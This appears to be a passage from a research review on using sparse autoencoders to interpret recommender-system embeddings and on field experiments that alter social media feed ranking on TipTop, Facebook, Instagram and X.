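The researchers defined 75 habits, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "birdwatcher", and gave each of 100,000 invented shoppers two to six of them. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote a purchase history for each shopper in the right proportions, with 5–20% of orders unrelated to the shopper's habits. The researchers then made embeddings in two ways, by averaging embeddings of the product names and by training a transformer to predict each shopper's next purchase. The autoencoder had 300 components and was trained without the list of habits.

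They counted a habit as recovered if a component pointed in nearly the same direction as the habit, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The table also shows how closely each method reproduced individual shoppers' mixes of habits, with 1 being a perfect match. FastICA looks for statistically independent components, and K-means encoding groups users into clusters and compares each user with the cluster centres.

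| Method | Habits recovered, averaged product embeddings | Habits recovered, transformer embeddings | Match with each shopper's mix, transformer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 100% | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 |
| FastICA | 95% | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means encoding | 79% | 52% | 0.45 |
| Best possible linear method | – | – | 0.78 |

The autoencoder clearly did best on the transformer, which is the more realistic case. When the researchers gave the transformer only 64 numbers to represent the 75 habits, which forced it to use superposition, the autoencoder recovered 71% of them and FastICA recovered none.

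A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, though, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In an embedding of 256 numbers, a random direction would almost never come that close. But in the smallest embeddings the researchers tried, with 16 numbers, roughly a quarter of the habits would match at least one of 300 random directions by chance. The autoencoder's recovery rate of around 80% at that size is therefore less impressive than the same rate would be in a larger embedding, and K-means encoding did equally well.

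A component can also match a habit's direction but measure that habit poorly in individual shoppers. With the transformer embeddings, the typical component's activation correlated at only 0.28 with the weight of the habit it matched best. Part of the reason is feature splitting, in which several components share one habit, each active for different shoppers. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because a component tailored to a subgroup needs smaller activations in total. Merging components that pointed in similar directions raised the correlation to 0.54, still below FastICA's 0.62.

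Splitting could make it harder to find a feature for users' attraction to hostile posts. If the autoencoder had one component for insults about football and another for insults about politics, neither would look like a general feature. A researcher who switched off only one would see a small change in the feed and might wrongly conclude that hostility had little effect on recommendations.

### Real shoppers and film viewers

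The invented shoppers were built to fit the theory, so Kozaczuk and colleagues also ran tests on two real datasets. One contains 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American shoppers, who also answered a survey about life events. The other, MovieLens, has a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Nobody knows the true habits of the people in these datasets, so the researchers tested whether the named components could find people who fit a description, such as "coffee enthusiast" or "fans of Woody Allen films".

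A language model picked the components whose names fitted the description, and the system ranked people by their activations on those components. The researchers measured lift, which is how many times more common people who fit the description are among those picked than in the whole group. For six kinds of shopper, such as gardeners and board gamers, lift was 1.93, compared with 1.39 for a method that compared the description directly with the names of the categories people had bought from.

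The average lift for two life events, having a baby and moving house, was 5.3. About 21.5% of the shoppers had moved, so the lift for moving could not exceed 4.65, and the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.95. So at least 31% of the people picked as new parents had reported a new baby, compared with 5% of everyone.

The result is striking because the system never saw the survey, but new parents are easy to identify because they buy baby products. The survey also asked about events such as divorce and changing jobs, which the researchers left out because too few people had reported them or because they didn't show up in the categories people bought from. A divorce may well change someone's mood and what they spend time looking at late at night, but shopping categories reveal little about either.

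On MovieLens, the autoencoder found people no better than K-means encoding, so the simpler method had picked up most of the same information. But the autoencoder's components overlapped less. For fans of *Jurassic Park*, the five most typical K-means components all described some form of comedy, while the autoencoder's five covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

In the film test, the researchers defined the right answers by film titles, and the language model also relied on titles to name the components, so the system may have just been matching titles. To check, they searched for people by age group, gender and occupation, which no part of the system had seen. The components ranked a member of the right group above a non-member 58–60% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that used only titles and 50% for guessing. Film embeddings therefore contain only a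 little information about people's age, gender and occupation.

Naming the components also makes that information easier to use. Someone with the embeddings and a few users' histories could type in "new parents" and get a list of people, without training a classifier on users who had disclosed that they were new parents. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk, but point out that a company could also use the names to find and remove sensitive components.

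### Changing a component

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried to show that a component of a sparse autoencoder affects what people see. ("Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.) They trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon Fashion purchases and reviews, giving each of about 182,000 products an embedding of 20 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 50 components on these embeddings.

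They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It has to rebuild each embedding from the first 5 components alone, then from the first 10, and so on up to 50. The early components should therefore learn broad properties and the later ones finer distinctions, which reduces splitting. As expected, the first 22 components got vague labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and many of the later ones got more specific labels. Claude Opus 4.5 chose each label after seeing the names and categories of the 25 products that activated the component most.

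Six components responded mainly to women's products, including dresses, lingerie and shoes. The recommender had no input for gender, so this is a learned feature that nobody specified. The researchers then multiplied these six activations by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users and looked at the top 50 recommendations for each.

| Six women's-product components | Women's products | Men's products | Recommendations shared with the original list |
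|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

The changes are in the expected direction, and larger multipliers raised the share of women's products further. But one percentage point of 50 recommendations is half a product per user. Alfasi and colleagues call this causal validation, which is too strong. They report no margin of error for the 50 users and don't compare the six components with six random ones, so chance could explain a shift this small.

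The design may also have weakened the effect. The researchers trained the autoencoder on products but say they changed the users' representations. Matrix factorisation represents users and products in the same space, but users may occupy a different part of it, and components that describe products well may not describe users well. One of the six components also had a clear label, "women's apparel", although the products that activated it were far apart in the embedding, so a language model can apparently find a sensible common label for products that the recommender treats as rather different.

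### Keeping the recommender's predictions intact

An autoencoder can rebuild an embedding closely and still make the prediction much worse. For a user at (0.1, 3) and an item at (1, 0.2), the score is the dot product, 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Suppose one autoencoder rebuilds the item as (0.8, 0.2) and another rebuilds it as (1, 0). Both have a squared error of 0.04, but the first gives a score of 0.68 and the second gives 0.1, so the second has lost most of what made the item suit this user.

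To avoid this, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, added a loss term that penalises any change in the recommender's predictions. During training, they calculate it by passing the rebuilt user and item embeddings through the original recommender, whose parameters stay fixed. In the example, this penalty would be 0.0004 for the first autoencoder and 0.36 for the second.

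The researchers tested this on a matrix factorisation model and a neural network, using data from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. GPT-4.5 named each component based on the items that activated it most strongly. The researchers then measured purity, the share of a component's top items that belonged to the named category. The table gives the purity of some components for their top 50 items.

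| Label | Matrix factorisation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horror films | 100% | 96% |
| Comedy films | 100% | 66% |
| Romance films | 74% | 72% |
| Crime films | 52% | 48% |
| Action films | 60% | No component found |
| Metal music | 92% | 82% |
| Country music | 56% | 40% |

The labels fit some categories well and others poorly. Arviv and colleagues describe the fit for country music as near-perfect, which is true of the top 10 artists but not the top 50. Some of the errors come from incomplete records, because crime films without the official tag are counted as errors.

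The changes had more visible effects than they did on Amazon Fashion. When the researchers raised one activation in the embedding of Bob Dylan, he entered the top 30 recommendations for people who mostly listened to metal, electronic music or contemporary pop. They suggest using the same method to steer children towards children's films or to hide horror from sensitive viewers. A platform could also use it to push an item on people who had shown no interest in it.

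One component in each model responded to popular items of any genre. Its top 50 films were, on average, among the most popular 4–6%. For someone looking for biases, this is the paper's most interesting component because it tracks how people behave towards an item instead of what the item is. The researchers could recognise it because popularity is easy to count.

Without the extra penalty, the rebuilt recommender's top 30 lists matched the original's poorly. With a heavy penalty, they matched well, but the components became harder to interpret. A middle setting gives readable components, but they describe a slightly different recommender from the one users have.

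Engineers could avoid that gap by building the recommender itself out of sparse embeddings. Vančura and Alves (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, did this with a model from the recommendation company Recombee. They made its embeddings ten times smaller without losing accuracy and 100 times smaller with a 2.5% loss, and the active entries sorted the items into readable groups. The recommender uses these entries directly. This would help outsiders only if a platform built its model this way and let them see it.

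### Whether the components are real

A language model shown ten users will usually find something they have in common, so a plausible name is weak evidence that a component means anything. Two 2026 papers make a related criticism of work on language models. According to Kozaczuk and colleagues, who respond to both papers, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions stay random can match fully trained ones when there are many more components than entries in the embedding. Cui and colleagues found that autoencoders can fail to recover a language model's true features.

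If random directions do as well as trained ones, good scores don't show that training discovered the model's own features. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested this on their invented shoppers, using a version of the autoencoder whose directions stay close to their random starting values. It did about as well as the trained autoencoder only on the smallest embeddings, which had far fewer entries than the autoencoder's 300 components. When the two numbers were closer, the trained version did better. They also argue that their results answer Cui and colleagues, because the shoppers' true habits were known and the autoencoder recovered most of them.

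In their reply, the researchers show convincingly that training matters in at least one setting, and they concede the point about very large numbers of components. But they designed the invented shoppers as sparse mixtures of habits, the case where the method should work, and real users may not be like that. They left the random version out of their tests on real data because those autoencoders had only four times as many components as entries, a ratio at which the trained version had won on the invented data. However, only the comparison on real data could have persuaded a sceptic.

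Some of the autoencoder's advantage also comes from the model used to name the features. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Llama 3.3, an open model, the names stayed similar and the autoencoder still had the highest average lift, but its lead over the simpler methods shrank. Llama also gave almost every name the same confidence score, about 0.92, so the scores couldn't be used to filter out doubtful names.

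Researchers on language models have also had doubts about sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 post in which a Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Recommenders may be an easier case, since tastes for films or dog food are simpler than what a language model has to represent. On the evidence so far, sparse autoencoders are a reasonable way to generate guesses about what a recommender has learned, but each guess needs its own test.

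### No bias feature so far

No published study appears to have isolated a feature related to a cognitive bias in a working feed ranker, though companies may have done such work privately. Published studies have identified features for genres, products and habits, mostly using old public datasets of films, music and shopping.

Other work on recommenders has the same focus. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) inserts a sparse autoencoder into the middle of a recommender and finds components that each have largely one meaning and can be used to steer its recommendations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) studies models that read a user's history and reports that changing a component has effects that fit its name. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) comes closest to the subject because it adjusts components to control popularity bias, but that bias is a system's tendency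 to favour popular items, not a tendency in its users.

Features for toxic content appear in the literature as assumptions. Kalra uses an example with three invented users and two films to illustrate how a platform might work, and supposes that one of the model's two factors represents toxic films. The example explains the mechanism well, but nobody found such a feature in the Indian platform's model.

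One reason for the gap is that researchers name components using language models that are given titles, categories and viewing histories, so the names can only describe what those records support. Kozaczuk and colleagues also discard names with a confidence below 0.6, and they expect low scores for components that track something outside the titles and categories. On MovieLens this removed about a third of the components. If the autoencoder had found a component for "people who can't look away from an argument", this filter would probably have removed it.

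The data are another reason. People usually put some thought into buying a coffee grinder or rating a film, so haste distorts this behaviour less than it distorts scrolling. The datasets also contain no record of pauses, mutes or angry replies. An autoencoder can't recover a bias from a model's embeddings if capturing that bias didn't help the model predict its training data.

A bias that all users share equally would be hard to find this way, even in a feed. It would make quarrels popular without making users' embeddings differ, so it might become part of a popularity component. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare posts that were equally popular with different audiences, or measure from the posts themselves how much of their popularity came from hostility.

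Researchers could also mistake heavy use for a psychological trait. Kozaczuk and colleagues found components on MovieLens that tracked only how many films people had watched. To detect these, they compared the people who activated a component with others who had watched equally many films. If the two groups watched the same kinds of film, they labeled the component "heavy-watcher engagement axis" instead of the taste the language model had suggested. A component that seemed to track compulsiveness on a social network would need the same check.

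### The small model that X released

X's release gives outsiders a rare chance to look for such a feature in a model trained on a real feed. According to *Phoenix*, the README file for that part of the code, the small released model is a snapshot from training on the same real-time engagement data as the live one. *Phoenix* lists 128 numbers per embedding and four layers, but *X For You Feed Algorithm* lists 256 numbers and two layers. The configuration file in the download should settle which is right.

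Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what this model learned. Research on X's ranking has mostly examined the weights. For example, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the 2023 system and focuses on the step that adds up the predicted reactions, because a platform can easily change it.

The model's lookup tables would be awkward to analyse with an autoencoder. The model keeps a million slots each for users, posts and authors, and uses two hash functions to assign each user, post or author to slots. If 300 million accounts used X, an average user slot would hold information about 600 of them, so a feature found in the user table would mix the tastes of strangers. It would make more sense to train the autoencoder on the transformer's activations after it has combined a user's history with a candidate post.

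Naming the components would take extra work because the model receives no text. The release includes the identifiers of about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period, so researchers could look up those posts and ask people to rate how hostile they are. Sports fans do quarrel, but a component that tracked hostility in these posts might track only the rivalry between two clubs, and the sample has no posts on other topics to test this. The snapshot also contains nothing learned from later posts.

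A simpler experiment wouldn't need an autoencoder. The release includes an editable example history of three sports posts that a user liked and paused on. Researchers could give the model one history of hostile posts and another of calm posts by the same authors, then compare its predictions for new hostile posts. If hostile histories raised the predicted chance of a reply across many clubs and sports, the model would be tracking something like a taste for hostility. An autoencoder could then help find which part of the model does this, and changing that part would test whether the predictions depend on it.

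Even this wouldn't show that the component represents a bias. Some people enjoy arguing about football and would say so, and for them it would represent a preference. The released model predicts likes, replies and pauses separately, so researchers could check whether the component raises pauses and replies much more than likes. That pattern would suggest automatic behaviour but wouldn't prove it, since people also reply to things they care about. Researchers would still have to ask the users with the highest activations whether they wanted those posts, and the released model doesn't identify those users.

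## What happens when the ranking is changed

Audits can show that a ranked feed contains more hostile posts than a chronological one, but not how the same people would behave with a different feed. To find that out, researchers change the feed for a random group of users and leave it unchanged for others. The two groups start out alike on average in tastes, age and politics, so a clear difference between them afterwards must come from the change.

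### Random posts on an Indian video app

Kalra ran an experiment of this kind with a platform she calls TipTop, which resembles TikTok and has almost 200 million monthly users. From 10 February 2023, TipTop showed about 2 million users random posts, while about 6 million others kept the usual personalised feed. Her main analysis covers the first month and 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

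TipTop's ranker uses a form of matrix factorisation. Every day, engineers replaced each treated user's embedding with new random numbers close to the average user's, which removed what the model had learned about that person. They left the posts' embeddings unchanged. In the small quarrel model, this would be like replacing a quarrel-lover's 0.71 with about 0.05. The model would then score quarrels at +0.04 and calm posts at −0.04, instead of +0.5 and −0.5, so the user's feed would hardly depend on tone.

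Kalra counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 out of 1 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. She was mainly interested in posts attacking India's Muslim minority, but the tool also flags sexist and homophobic posts, so she repeated the analysis on political posts, where most of the toxic ones were anti-Muslim.

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random posts | Change |
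|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | about 7 hours | about 4.5 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

People saw 27% fewer toxic posts, partly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind and partly because a smaller share of them was toxic. By the totals in the table, the two causes contributed equally, since viewing and the toxic share each fell by 14%, the latter from 7.6% to 6.5%. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), the abstract of a talk, Kalra attributes the fall mainly to lower usage by people with more interest in toxic posts. That could still be right, because the toxic share of all viewing drops when those people use the app less, even if nobody's feed becomes less toxic.

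The effect of the change depended on how toxic users' earlier feeds had been. Among the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds, those who kept the personalised feed saw 38 toxic posts in the month. Those who got random posts saw 49% fewer, and their total viewing fell by 23%. In a later survey, users given random posts who had shown a strong earlier interest in toxic posts also reported spending more time on other video apps, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When given random posts, the fifth with the least toxic feeds saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because personalisation had been filtering some out, and they viewed as much as before.

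Kalra estimates that giving everyone the random feed would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. She also says that each lost rupee corresponds to 2.5 fewer toxic posts for the average user, but her other figures imply about 260. The average user sees 5 fewer toxic posts and has 35.5 fewer views, which loses TipTop about 0.02 rupees at 0.55 rupees per thousand views.

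### How much taste explains

Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes drive most of their behaviour and that the algorithm has limited influence. Her most striking evidence is that users were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they had seen on the random feed than on the personalised one (4.7% against 4.0%). That figure weights every user equally, and dividing all toxic shares by all toxic views gives a smaller rise of about 10%. Either way, toxic posts were an exception, since the sharing rate for all posts fell from 7.5% on the personalised feed to 5.7% on the random one.

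Treated users seem to have shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. They also searched more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views. If someone likes to send one or two toxic posts to friends every few months, the proportion they share rises when they see fewer.

To measure the influence of the feed, Kalra uses a model in which

s = q^θ · p^(1−θ)

Here s is the fraction of a user's shared posts that are toxic, q is the toxic fraction of their feed, p is their own taste for toxic posts, and θ measures how much the feed influences them. She estimates θ at 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.06. Suppose a user's taste is 8% and the toxic fraction of their feed falls from 8% to 4%. The toxic fraction of their shared posts would fall only to 8 × 0.5^0.16 = 7.2%. If θ were 1, it would fall to 4%.

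The estimate assumes that the personalised feed has already settled at exactly the user's taste before the experiment starts, so q equals p. If a ranker had found a weakness that the user regrets, or had made a taste stronger, the model would count the result as taste. Kalra's registered plan similarly aims to separate users' "preferences for hate speech and biases against out-group members" from amplification by the algorithm. The design can separate the user's influence from the algorithm's, but not a preference from a bias.

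One month without personalisation didn't weaken people's taste for sharing toxic posts. Political attitudes also hardly differed between the groups in a survey of over 8,000 people after the experiment, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. The average user had joined only in 2022, so TipTop had a few years at most to shape its users, although other apps might have had longer.

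The 35% fall in time spent is weaker evidence that people valued their feeds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive scrolling, making items less tempting can cut a visit from 19 items to 11, a 42% fall, while raising its value to the user from 11 to 19. Random posts probably made many people's feeds worse, because the posts were less popular as well as less personal. But the time figure alone can't show whether users lost something they valued or stopped doing something they found hard to stop. The registered plan also includes asking people how much they would pay for personalisation, which would be a more deliberate measure of what they value, but the answer isn't among Kalra's four main findings.

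### Posts in order of time

A chronological feed also removes the ranking but still shows posts from the accounts a person follows. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this change during the 2020 US election. They moved consenting users to chronological feeds and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other side did not change significantly.

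The Meta project also tested removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that this cut political content by nearly 20% and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It had no significant effect on polarisation, but it left people knowing less about the news. Together, the project's results suggested that Meta's ranking influenced what people saw and how long they stayed without changing their opinions.

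However, taking ranking away from people who have used it for years only tests whether its effects wear off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both adding and removing ranking, with 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They asked which feed each person already used (1,206 used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one), then paid each person to use one of the two, assigned at random.

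| Outcome (change in standard deviations) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect in every row except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect in any row. The difference isn't due to a lack of precision. The combined measure of attitudes moved by 0.12 when the ranking went on and by 0.02 when it went off, and the second estimate has a standard error of only about 0.02, so a reversal of −0.12 would have been easy to see.

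Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed more posts by political activists (27% of posts against 22%), more conservative posts (17% against 15%) and far fewer posts by news organisations (11% against 27%). Users whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who later leave the ranked feed still follow those accounts. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of the users who had been switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting.

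This bears out the doubt about the chronological baseline in Milli and colleagues' audit, which may already have reflected the effects of earlier ranking.

It is also field evidence that a ranked feed can change its users, which the simulations of shifting tastes had to assume. But it doesn't show that X's ranker performed better by changing people's views, or that training favoured a model that changed them. Some of the asymmetry may come from differences between users. Those who began on the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't record. The effect came mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

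### Moving hostile posts down

Switching between feeds changes everything about them at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of content on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The researchers recruited American users in July and August 2024, during the election campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. A browser extension reordered each person's ranked feed before it appeared.

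A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing, and flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants viewed. For the next seven days, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, and a parallel one added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged.

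| Outcome (difference from the control group) | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth to the other party after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two points out of 100 is a small change, though the researchers compare it to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. The confidence intervals for warmth almost reach zero (0.2 to 4.1 for moving posts down, −4.8 to −0.2 for adding them). The evidence is stronger than either interval alone, because the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions and ratings collected inside the feed agreed with the final survey.

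However, removing nine tenths of the flagged posts changed warmth by about as much as adding a quarter more. If the change in warmth were proportional to the change in the number of posts seen, the addition would have lowered warmth by about 0.5 points, not 2.5. The difference could be due to chance, since −0.5 lies within the interval, or the added posts may have had more effect because the researchers chose ones that matched the participant's own politics. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in ratings people gave while using the feed, not in the survey afterwards.

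The 2024 version reports no significant change in usage, and its abstract reports none in like or repost rates. When the researchers moved hostile posts down, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Both rates rose when the researchers added hostile posts. A 16% fall in likes would matter to a company, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the fall was real.

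### Ranking for something other than engagement

The experiments so far removed or adjusted an engagement ranking. A platform could instead score posts by something else, such as the values that a person says matter to them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses a language model to label how far each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. It combines the labels with weights that raise or lower each value for that user. In a simple version,

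score = Σ (user's weight for a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of +1 and dominance a weight of −1. A post asking for volunteers at a food bank expresses caring and scores 1. A post that praises nurses while sneering at a rival party expresses both and scores 0.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed ranked once by their values and once by engagement, and had to pick the one that reflected their values. The first experiment took the weight of each value from a questionnaire, and the second let participants set the weights with controls. Participants could tell the feeds apart, but up to a point, this got harder as they adjusted more values. On average, the two rankings put any two posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

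Participants only had to recognise a feed, not use it over time, so the study doesn't show how much less or more people would use X if it ranked posts this way. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which moving antidemocratic posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement, but that is a much smaller change than reordering the whole feed.

Ranking by survey answers would work differently because it needs a new prediction inside the ranker. The platform would train the model on a sample of users' answers to a question such as whether they want more posts like this one. It would then multiply the predicted chance of a yes by a weight and add the result to the post's score. In the reply example, the calm post scored 0.10 and the quarrel 0.27 with X's August 2026 weights for likes and replies. If the predicted chance of a yes is 60% for the calm post and 30% for the quarrel, the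 calm post moves ahead once the survey weight is above about 0.57, because its 0.30 lead in the survey prediction then makes up for the 0.17 gap in score.

A live feed ranked by survey answers would have few labels to train on, and the people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Milli and colleagues had ratings of every post but only simulated their feed, and none of the other experiments described here ranked a live feed this way, so they don't show how much it would reduce usage. If the engagement ranking had been relying on impulse, usage should fall and satisfaction rise, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A trial that measured only usage would then make a successful change look like a failure.

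### Why the experiments disagree

| Change | Platform and length | What happened to the ranker | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | TipTop, first month | Same model, random user embeddings | Time down 35% |
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram, three months | Bypassed | Time down substantially |
| Ranking switched off | X, seven weeks | Bypassed | No significant change |
| Hostile posts moved down | X, seven days | Output reordered | No significant change |

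The results differ partly because the experiments replaced the ranking with different kinds of feed. People on TipTop rarely follow each other, so showing them random posts removed nearly all the effects of their earlier choices. A chronological feed on Facebook or X still reflects those choices through the accounts people follow. This may be why usage fell sharply on TipTop but barely changed when X users switched the ranking off. It can't explain the large fall on Facebook and Instagram, where people also follow accounts. Perhaps people there relied on the ranking to sort through many posts, but the experiments didn't test this.

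Both short and long studies can miss effects. Some effects fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' study seems to have done, while others, like following new accounts on X, take time to build up. A seven-day study could miss people gradually leaving a duller feed, and a three-month study could miss a change in mood that lasted an afternoon.

Some outcomes also change more easily than others. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views about current events but none in partisanship or hostility to the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in hostility, but they removed almost all of one kind of post, whereas X's own ranking had only a moderate effect on hostility in Milli and colleagues' audit. Kalra's survey could rule out only differences of about 5 percentage points or more, so it might have missed small shifts in attitudes like those found on X.

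None of these experiments retrained a ranker on a different objective. On TipTop, 99% of users kept their usual feeds, so people who write hostile posts had no reason to stop. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, those people would lose readers and might write differently. The recorded behaviour of users would change too, and the next model would learn from it. A company starts this process when it alters a weight for everyone, as X did with its boost for replies to friends, but without a control group outsiders can't separate the effects from those of other events that month.

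### Bias or demand

Exploiting a bias and satisfying a demand both raise engagement, so a fall in engagement after a ranking change doesn't show which the ranker was doing. The clearest evidence for demand comes from TipTop, where users kept sharing toxic posts with friends at least as readily after the feed stopped supplying them. This suggests demand because sharing a post takes more thought than watching it. Users' move to other apps also suggests demand, although the evidence for it is self-reported and statistically uncertain.

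Hostile posts on X are harder to classify. Moving them down people's feeds left people less angry and less sad, which suggests that the posts had been upsetting them. But, as with the negative Upworthy headlines, people may still have wanted to see the posts. Piccardi and colleagues also found that flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general drew more than other posts. A ranker would then increase engagement by favouring political posts, and would show more hostile posts as a result. The engagement finding is exploratory, and it comes from feeds that X had already ranked, where posts of both kinds had probably gone to the people most likely to react to them.

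The best hint of a bias comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. X shows the ranked feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had usually chosen it. When the researchers put some of these people on the ranked feed, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their use of X therefore seems to conflict with their deliberate choice of feed, but they may simply have discovered that they liked the ranked feed. Their life satisfaction didn't measurably change.

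At the end of the study, the researchers could stop paying people, have everyone choose a feed, and check a month later which one they were using. Everyone would need to choose because some people stay on a default setting out of habit. If most of those who had used X more on the ranked feed went back to the chronological one, it would look like they hadn't wanted the extra use. If most stayed on the ranked feed, it would look like they had wanted it.
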